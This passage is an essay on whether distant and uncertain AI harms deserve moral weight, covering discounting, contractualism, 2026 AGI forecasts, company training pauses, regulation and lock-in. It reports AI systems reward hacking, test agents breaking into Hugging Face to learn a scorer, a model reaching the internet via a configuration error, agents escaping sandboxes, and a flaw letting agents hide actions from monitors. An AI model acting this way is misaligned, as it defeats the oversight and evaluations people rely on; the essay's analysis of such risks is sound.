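We can't name any of the three, so if a death counted for less because the victim was unknown, the factory's owner could use this excuse as easily as we could, and few of us would accept it from him. Parfit made the same point about the arrow shot into a faraway wood. Voice for Arran, a local magazine, quotes him as saying that being unable to identify the victim "is no excuse."

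Some moral theories do treat unknown victims differently. Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. They compare individuals' complaints and don't add small ones into a large total. This makes it difficult to judge a small risk to many people.

Suppose the river supplies a million people, one of whom will die unless the town installs a filter that costs each resident $50. On an *ex ante* view, which is based on people's prospects before the outcome is known, each resident can complain only about a one in a million chance of death. Many might accept that risk to save $50. On an *ex post* view, which is based on how things turn out, somebody will die, and that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about $50. If everybody knew that the pollution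 would kill one particular man with a rare allergy, both views would support installing the filter.

Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In cases like this one, the view has the advantage of allowing a policy that every resident would prefer for her own sake. But here the residents who run the risk also save the money. If people today keep the $50 each and a million people in 2226 run the risk, nobody in 2226 gains anything. We can still argue that a one in a million risk gives each of them only a weak complaint, but not that the policy is in everyone's interest.

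Emma Curran applies this way of thinking to longtermism in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). She argues that efforts to help people in the far future, especially by reducing the risk of catastrophe, give each of those people only a very weak claim to our help. Each person's chance of being helped is tiny, even though the total benefit may be enormous. If we may not add up weak claims, they can't outweigh the strong claim of somebody who will die of malaria this year. Her argument seriously challenges views like Tarsney's, in which tiny chances of helping vast numbers of people decide what we should do. But it depends on a disputed view about adding up claims, and it concerns helping people more than harming them.

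The *ex ante* view also makes a claim weak when the chance of helping any one person is small, whatever the date. The victims of the polluted river have weak claims on this view although they are alive today. A future person's claim could be much stronger, as long as we don't consider each possible person separately. Any particular possible person will almost certainly never be born, so her chance of being poisoned is close to zero however dangerous the well is. To account for distant harms, a contractualist has to consider whoever will be drinking from the well. If twenty people will be drinking from it when the container leaks, and the leak will kill one of them, each has a 1 in 20 chance of dying. Each therefore has a strong complaint if we don't make a repair of moderate cost, whether the leak comes in 10 years or in 1,000.

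## How distant and how predictable AI harms are

In February 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that people on Mars might one day be dying of pollution, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now." He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or even thousands of years, too far away for him to know how to work on it. Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, repeated the comparison in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he didn't object to committees studying the danger but didn't want to be on one.

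Ng argued that nobody could do anything useful about the harm yet, and he based this on a guess about when it would come. He didn't claim that a death matters less because it comes later. A believer in pure time preference could have reached the same conclusion, though. If the harm were 300 years away, a discount rate of 1 percent would leave it 5 percent of its weight, and a rate of 5 percent would leave it less than a millionth. But few of the forecasts that people now discuss are anywhere near that late.

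### Forecasts of different events

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in spring 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median AI expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel, which also included superforecasters, will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

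The year 2050 is easy to misread because it depends on that assumption. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine median answers to two questions.

The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, gives much earlier dates for other events. One is the "automated coder," the point at which a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. This is roughly the point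 at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the new forecast most. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data for about 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. They also thought AI itself caused most of the acceleration.

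Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

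Readers of the report drew different conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also changed his forecast quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, but by the following autumn he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take AI more seriously, so his dates warrant some caution.

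| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if most panelists ever agree that it exists before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
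| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Hassabis | Autumn 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A company might replace its programmers in 2028, and it might still take two decades to build a system that beats nearly every lawyer and accountant at a reasonable price. But some forecasters do disagree. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, even though the institute's definition requires less ability. The panelists answered six months before METR published its report, so some of them may have changed their minds since.

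None of the events in the table is a harm. An AI system could do serious damage before anyone calls it AGI, or AGI could exist for years without causing a disaster. The researcher Paul Christiano comes closer to estimating when a harm could happen. According to thezvi, he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### A harm within one lifetime

Suppose AI causes a harm in 2050, 24 years after the survey. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the harm keeps 79 percent of its weight, and at 5 percent it keeps 31 percent. Even at the higher rate, a disaster that killed a million people would count as much as 310,000 deaths today.

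| Year of the harm | Weight at 1% a year | Weight at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 98% | 91% |
| 2050 | 79% | 31% |
| 2065 | 68% | 15% |
| 2100 | 48% | 3% |

We would need a discount rate of about 33 percent a year to reduce a harm in 2050 to a thousandth of its weight. At that rate, a death next year would count three-quarters as much as a death today, which hardly anybody believes.

Uncertainty about the date doesn't strengthen the case for ignoring the harm. If 2028, 2050 and 2100 are equally likely, the harm's average weight is 75 percent at the lower rate and 41 percent at the higher one. Averaging the dates first would be a mistake, as it is with uncertain hazard rates, and would give only 20 percent at the higher rate.

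Time preference makes a bigger difference to arguments about later generations. If humanity died out in 2050, people who might have lived in 2500 would never be born, and discounting at 5 percent a year gives their loss practically no weight. Anyone who accepts that rate can dismiss most of the astronomical numbers in arguments about extinction, but must still count the people who would die in 2050.

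Many of those people are alive now. If the median age is about 30 and people live to 70, as Friedman and colleagues assumed, well over half of the people alive today will still be alive in 2050. A woman who is 30 now and dies in an AI disaster at 54 already exists, so Earl's doubts about duties to people who don't exist yet don't apply to her. Neither does the non-identity problem, because nothing we do now can change whether she was born.

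We may not know in advance whether she will be among the victims, but that is also true of the villager downstream from the factory. In an extinction, everyone would be a victim, so a 1 in 100 chance of extinction would give every living person a 1 in 100 chance of being killed. This weakens Curran's objection that efforts to prevent catastrophes give each person only a tiny claim, but only partly, because any one effort may reduce the risk by very little.

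### How earlier forecasts fared

Whether we can predict such a harm is a separate question, and the answer may differ for its date, kind and severity. The best evidence about dates comes from forecasts of AI progress that we can now check.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast was also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI models had already solved 40 percent by the end of 2025, and 94 percent by September 2026.

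AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everybody. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was right. The other four were too early, including the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and the prediction that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025.

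The two records are compatible. The website deliberately selects the most prominent predictions, and bold claims about next year attract more attention than cautious ones. Five is also a very small sample. Todd's comparison covers more forecasters, but mostly over a short period of unusually fast progress. The older technology forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied may also have predicted developments too early, so no single correction would fix both kinds of error.

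Harm depends both on what AI models can do and on how quickly this changes people's lives. We have some evidence that people underestimate what models will soon be able to do, but less evidence that they underestimate how quickly the effects follow. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment yet, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

Even specialists who revise their forecasts every few months can be badly surprised. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly and admitted that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses." Less than three months later, they read METR's report as implying that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent. Lifland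 and colleagues investigated why the forecast had missed but reached no firm conclusion. Their new methods give median dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Opinions about AI 2027 have changed just as quickly. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic cited an estimate that AI's boost to programmers' productivity was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

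Some predictions are too vague to be judged right or wrong. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that Benaich gives no definition, so nobody will know how to grade it. Benaich did grade his ten predictions for the previous year, and judged two right, five partly right and three wrong.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks that forecasts of fast AI progress rely on the wrong measurements. Researchers often measure AI by how long a person would take to do the tasks it can complete. They mostly use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than real work. Naam looked at data from inside Google and OpenAI. AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, about 16 minutes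 at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

This is a serious objection to forecasts for 2027, but a much weaker reason to think that harm is centuries away. Naam himself points out that exponential growth closes a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. That would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months, and seven years at one doubling a year. A seven-year delay reduces the weight of a harm by 7 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent, and by 29 percent at 5 percent.

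### Failures that people described in advance

People can foresee how a machine will fail without knowing when it will. Researchers have worried for years that an AI system might pursue what its developers reward instead of what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives several early examples. In one from 2017, a simulated agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, designers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system flipped the red block upside down instead.

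A related worry is that a system will learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

These failures hurt nobody, and many of them involved very simple systems. But more capable systems have since caused damage. The Indian Express mentions several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scorer worked. As with the tomatoes, the system's behavior centered on how its performance was measured.

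That is some evidence that the broad kind of harm is predictable, although anyone who lists enough dangers will be right about a few. Other predictions have been less accurate. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the people behind AI 2027 admitted that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. Another participant replied that this prediction came from an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and not from AI 2027.

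AI will probably also cause harms that nobody has listed. In late 2026, American security agencies and several large technology companies issued statements about recent advances in cryptography, and the companies urged a rapid switch to new encryption methods. The details were still unclear when Mowshowitz discussed this in *AI #197*, but he warned that AI would gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance."

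### How bad the harm could be

Severity is the hardest of the three to predict, because the worst outcomes that people fear have no precedent. Thorstad examines a leading argument for expecting one of them, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
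3. Agents with the goals we want will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will lead to the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

People usually support the claims about goals and power by pointing out that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that it often is, but he thinks much less follows from this than people suppose. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Supporters still need to give a reason to think that AI agents would want power enough to disempower all of humanity for it.

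Thorstad doubts that bad training makes this likely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors to run more trials. Thorstad described that plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. He infers that advanced systems won't interpret instructions as crudely as the agent with the bucket.

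This is weak evidence about how a system will act, because a model that gives the right answer in a conversation may behave differently when it has tools and a score to improve. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Thorstad can reply that breaking into one company is very far from disempowering humanity.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to possible states of the world, an agent does better by keeping more options open. For example, an agent might be able to enter one of two rooms or shut itself down permanently. The rooms lead to several later states and shutdown leads to only one, so most assignments of rewards favor entering a room.

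Thorstad answers with an example called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland now offers the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. If an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same, then we can learn little about what it will do by counting its options.

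He also objects that "most assignments of rewards" is a poor guide to the agents people will actually train. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. The same may be true of an AI system with reasonable, if imperfect, training.

These objections are strong against the claim that almost any capable agent would try to take over. They don't show that no agent will, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion. How much this should reassure us depends on the probabilities. As an invented example, someone who gives each of the first five claims an 80 percent chance of being true, if the ones before it are, should put the chance of disempowerment at about 33 percent. If Thorstad persuades her to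 lower the fourth claim to 10 percent, her estimate falls to about 4 percent, which is still a high risk of losing control of the world. Her estimate would have to be far lower, perhaps one in a million, before the risk was similar to those she accepts every day.

Doubts about the first five claims concern whether the harm will happen. The sixth claim is about how much it would matter, and Thorstad mentions several reasons people have given for rejecting it. Some philosophers think that creating more happy people doesn't make the world better, so a future without them is no loss. Others fear that our descendants would suffer, or expect that wiser and more numerous beings might replace us. But these are mainly arguments about who should exist in the future. A philosopher could accept all of them and still think it terrible if, in 2050, an AI system killed a 54-year-old woman who wanted to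 go on living.

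## Whether acting now can change AI outcomes

Even if the danger to that woman is real, it gives people alive now a reason to act only if they can reduce it. They have to be able to influence how AI develops and know which measures reduce the danger. Their changes must also last until the harm would occur. For a harm in 2050, that means lasting 24 years, which is much easier than lasting the thousand years in Tarsney's calculations.

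### What companies and governments did in 2026

At least some people can change the course of AI. In 2026, two leading companies stopped or delayed work on their own most advanced models. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes the common tendency to talk as though AI's course were inevitable, and argues that people should contest its present course, although doing so is hard.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
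|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet |
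| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no particular incident behind the decision |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these interruptions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it monitors. They also led to repairs. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

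Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in its own systems, so they are better evidence that a company can stop when something goes wrong than that outsiders can make it stop. Outsiders did have some influence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

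Anthropic's delay is better evidence of deliberate choice, if it was genuine. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders can't easily tell which reader is right, so they can't easily know how much the delay changed.

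### How far one company's delay can reach

If a rival is certain to do what we refuse to do, our refusal may save nobody. An AI company's rival is usually a little behind, which limits what a delay can achieve. Suppose that one company would build a dangerous system in January 2030 and its nearest rival would build one in April. If the first company delays by six weeks, the system arrives six weeks later, but if it delays by a year, the system arrives only three months later, because the rival builds it first.

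WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. On those rough figures, one American company acting alone could delay a dangerous system by a few months at most, and all of them together by up to a year. A longer delay would require Chinese companies to take part. Fudan University summarizes a report that similarly concluded that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a pause by laboratories in several countries under verifiable conditions.

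The limit applies only to dates. A company that spends six weeks on security may build a safer system even if it finishes only slightly later. The gaps can also change. If followers make progress partly by copying the leader, a slower leader slows them too. Governments also influence the gaps through the supply of chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, and members of both parties in Congress are now trying to tighten the rules.

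Competition is the main reason companies don't stop for longer. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on September 12. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Caution may hurt companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, although a single day's price is poor evidence because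 investors may have had other reasons to buy.

### Laws, elections and a reluctant president

President Trump has resisted a government slowdown of AI. When the companies endorsed a slower pace, he replied that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Later that month he signed an accord with six technology executives, but it is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors.

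A president's refusal is a serious obstacle while he holds office, but it isn't permanent. In November, voters gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists proposals now before Congress, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, and mandatory incident reporting. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

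So far these are only proposals. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, and lawmakers disagree about whether federal rules should replace state rules. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting one leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Her version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

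States have done most of the regulating so far, but their laws may not last. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the state replaced the act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements."

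The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that people can change what AI companies do for weeks or months, but much weaker evidence that they can change outcomes over decades. Six weeks is about half of one percent of the time between 2026 and 2050, and nobody can yet observe whether any of this year's decisions made a disaster in 2050 less likely. How much a short delay matters also depends on when the danger comes. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, six weeks is a large part of the time left to prepare. If it arrives in 2045, a six-week delay now hardly matters, but there will be many more chances to act.

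### Measures that might do harm

Being able to change AI's course helps only if we know which changes are improvements. For many measures we face complex cluelessness, meaning that we have reasons for and against them but no clear way to weigh those reasons.

Safety research is one example. OpenAI wants to train its models to stop exploiting weaknesses in the tests that determine their rewards. A model that solves a problem instead of cheating is safer, but customers will also pay more for it, and the company can use it to build the next model sooner. The same research could therefore make each system less dangerous and bring more powerful systems closer. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If so, progress in safety will depend partly on improving the same abilities that make models dangerous.

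A pause might also do harm by letting a less careful company take the lead. In the discussion of Anthropic's delay, a commenter called RogerDearnaley illustrates this worry with invented figures. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI first, and 60 percent if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67 percent. If Anthropic alone drops out, the chance falls to 60 percent.

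The reasoning is valid, but every company can use it. Suppose two rivals each believe that a good outcome is 80 percent likely if they win and 60 percent likely if the other does. Each then has a reason to keep racing, even if both think a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 percent. At most one of them can be right about being safer, and people who run companies have obvious motives to overrate their own caution. The figures give a far stronger reason to slow down together than to race. This is also why OpenAI asks for shared standards that would let a company go beyond certain levels of ability only after showing that its safeguards are good enough.

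Suppose a measure would lower the risk of disaster by two percentage points if it works as intended, and raise it by one point if it backfires. It lowers the risk in expectation if the chance of backfiring is below two-thirds. Someone whose evidence allows any chance from 40 to 80 percent can't say whether to adopt it, since the expected effect ranges from a reduction of 0.8 points to an increase of 0.4. The maximality rule that Mogensen defends would permit either adopting or rejecting the measure.

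This is a serious problem for some measures, but one reply is that the doubt doesn't favor carrying on as before. Training the next model on schedule also has enormous effects that nobody can foresee, so a company that says "we don't know that a pause would help" has given no reason to continue. *How to make the future better*, an essay on improving the long-term future, admits that many of the actions it considers carry risks, such as furthering an international arms race, but doing nothing can also lead to an arms race.

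Another reply is that the reasons for and against a measure aren't always evenly balanced. Anthropic, for example, plans to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Better protection helps whether we are more afraid of criminals, foreign governments or careless rivals. It might make a company overconfident and lead it to train something more dangerous, but this possibility is a much weaker reason than those for protection. Greaves's conditions require more than a conceivable way that a measure could do harm.

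We can also combine measures so that one reduces the danger of another. If safety research speeds up development, a speed limit could offset some of that acceleration. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. Two weeks is short, but the principle is sensible. Better protection of model weights also makes a pause less risky, because rivals can't use the time to catch up by stealing them.

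Bracketing, which Kollin and colleagues propose for effects we are clueless about, helps less with a unilateral pause than with bednets. We were unsure only how bednets would affect later generations, but we are unsure how a pause would affect people alive today. If we can't tell whether it would make an AI disaster in 2050 more or less likely, bracketing means setting aside the effects on the people the pause is meant to protect.

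### How a change could become permanent

A change that reduces the risk in 2050 could easily fade before 2500. If the difference a safety law makes shrinks by about 5 percent a year, 30 percent of it is left after 24 years and practically nothing after 500. Anyone who hopes to influence the far future through AI policy therefore needs a reason to expect some changes to stop fading.

The usual reason for thinking that acting now can change AI outcomes is lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes very hard to reverse for a long time. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to survive for an extremely long time. *What is lock-in?* quotes, among others, a narrower definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, in which values are locked in if a single AI-based agency makes the world's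 highest-level decisions and its values never change.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technologically feasible. Their case has three steps.

1. **Preserving information.** The founders of an institution must be able to record what they want so that the record never changes.
2. **Executing intentions.** The institution must keep doing what the record requires, long after the founders are gone.
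3. **Preventing disruption.** Nothing inside or outside the institution may overthrow it.

The first step is the easiest to accept, because computers can copy a file exactly and compare the copies. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its founding values, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in any year, and replaces damaged copies every New Year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10^30, and the chance of losing the record over a billion years is about 1 in 10^21. A human tradition can't be preserved this reliably, because each generation learns it imperfectly from the last.

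The second step depends on AI systems that can act on the record. Human institutions rely on officials who retire, die and have their own views. An AI system with a detailed account of the founders' values could apply them to new cases, and its operators could replace it with an identical copy whenever it wore out. This assumes somebody can build an AI system that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. If nobody can, the founders won't get the future they wanted, although an AI system's unintended goals might last just as long.

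For the third step, Finnveden and colleagues examine what has made institutions unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, aging and death, and technological or social changes that favor new values. Each would be less of a threat to an institution run by AI and powerful enough to have no rivals. No foreign army could invade it, its leaders would not age, and it could forbid technologies that might undermine it. In the forum post *AGI and lock-in*, they conclude that such institutions would, with high probability, competently pursue their values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

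In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that several developments other than extinction are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects. He is answering the objection that, over a long enough time, the effects of our actions will "wash out." Many who make this objection exempt extinction, and so conclude that longtermists should concentrate on survival instead of trying to make the future better. The developments he lists in his own summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, are AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways.

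A lead of a few years in rockets and AI might decide who dominates for millions of years. *How to make the future better* suggests that a country or company that claimed the solar system's unowned resources might gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, and could then outgrow everyone else without fighting a war.

### Doubts about lock-in

Even some people who believe in lock-in think the case for it has gaps. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, an advocate of the idea that this century could shape billions of years calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his own series, and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy." He could rely only on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it leaves several difficulties unresolved.

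Failures that affect every copy at once are harder to guard against than independent ones. For instance, the program that compares the copies could contain an error, or the institution's own guardians could decide to rewrite them. If the yearly chance of such a common failure were only one in a million, the record would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion. Nobody has run an institution of this kind for even a year, so an estimate of one in a million would be little more than a guess.

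A perfect record may also be hard to apply. Suppose the founders write in 2050 that their institution must protect "persons," and people later create computer simulations of human minds. Somebody would still have to decide whether the simulations count as persons. A more detailed record would settle more cases, but the founders couldn't anticipate everything that people might invent in a million years.

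The third step requires an institution so powerful that nobody can challenge it. If several countries or companies have comparable AI systems, they may keep changing the world in competition with each other, and no one's values will be secure. The argument also concerns what would be feasible. To estimate how likely it is, we would need to know whether anyone powerful enough will want permanent control and whether others will let them have it. Finnveden and colleagues treat likelihood as a separate question. MacAskill says he isn't very confident that the developments on his list will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to make steering them very valuable.

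Even if lock-in happens, a change that we make now must survive until then. Using the persistence formula, we can calculate how much of a difference would be left when lock-in preserved it:

| Years until lock-in | Share left if differences fade by 1% a year | Share left if they fade by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 37% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 200 | 14% | 0.005% |

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a good AI law by one percentage point, this difference fades by 5 percent a year, and there is a 5 percent chance that lock-in happens in 20 years and a 95 percent chance that it never happens. The campaign then changes the chance of a good permanent outcome by about 0.02 percentage points, assuming the law would determine which outcome becomes permanent. This small change would matter a great deal if the outcome affected trillions of people and each counted fully. It would matter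 much less to someone who accepts Mogensen's discount for distant generations, or who thinks very small chances should not dominate our decisions.

Lock-in also makes it harder to tell whether an action will help or harm. A law that concentrates AI in a few closely supervised companies might prevent accidents but also make it easier for one of them, or one government, to take permanent control. A law that spreads AI widely might have the opposite effects. In many countries, people in 1800 would have locked in slavery. Locking in values that seem excellent today could also be a disaster if they contain a mistake, because later generations couldn't correct it.

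### Whether to act now or wait

We know little about which measures will help, but if we wait to learn more, AI may become harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't predict its effects well enough to know how they should. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

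Clarke and Whittlestone discuss the dilemma as one reason governments fail to keep pace with new technologies. They mention others that apply to AI: developers know more about their products than regulators do, technology companies can pay higher salaries than governments, and industries lobby to keep arrangements that profit them. Their historical parallel is the late nineteenth century, when unregulated alternating-current power lines spread through New York City and caused a cluster of deaths.

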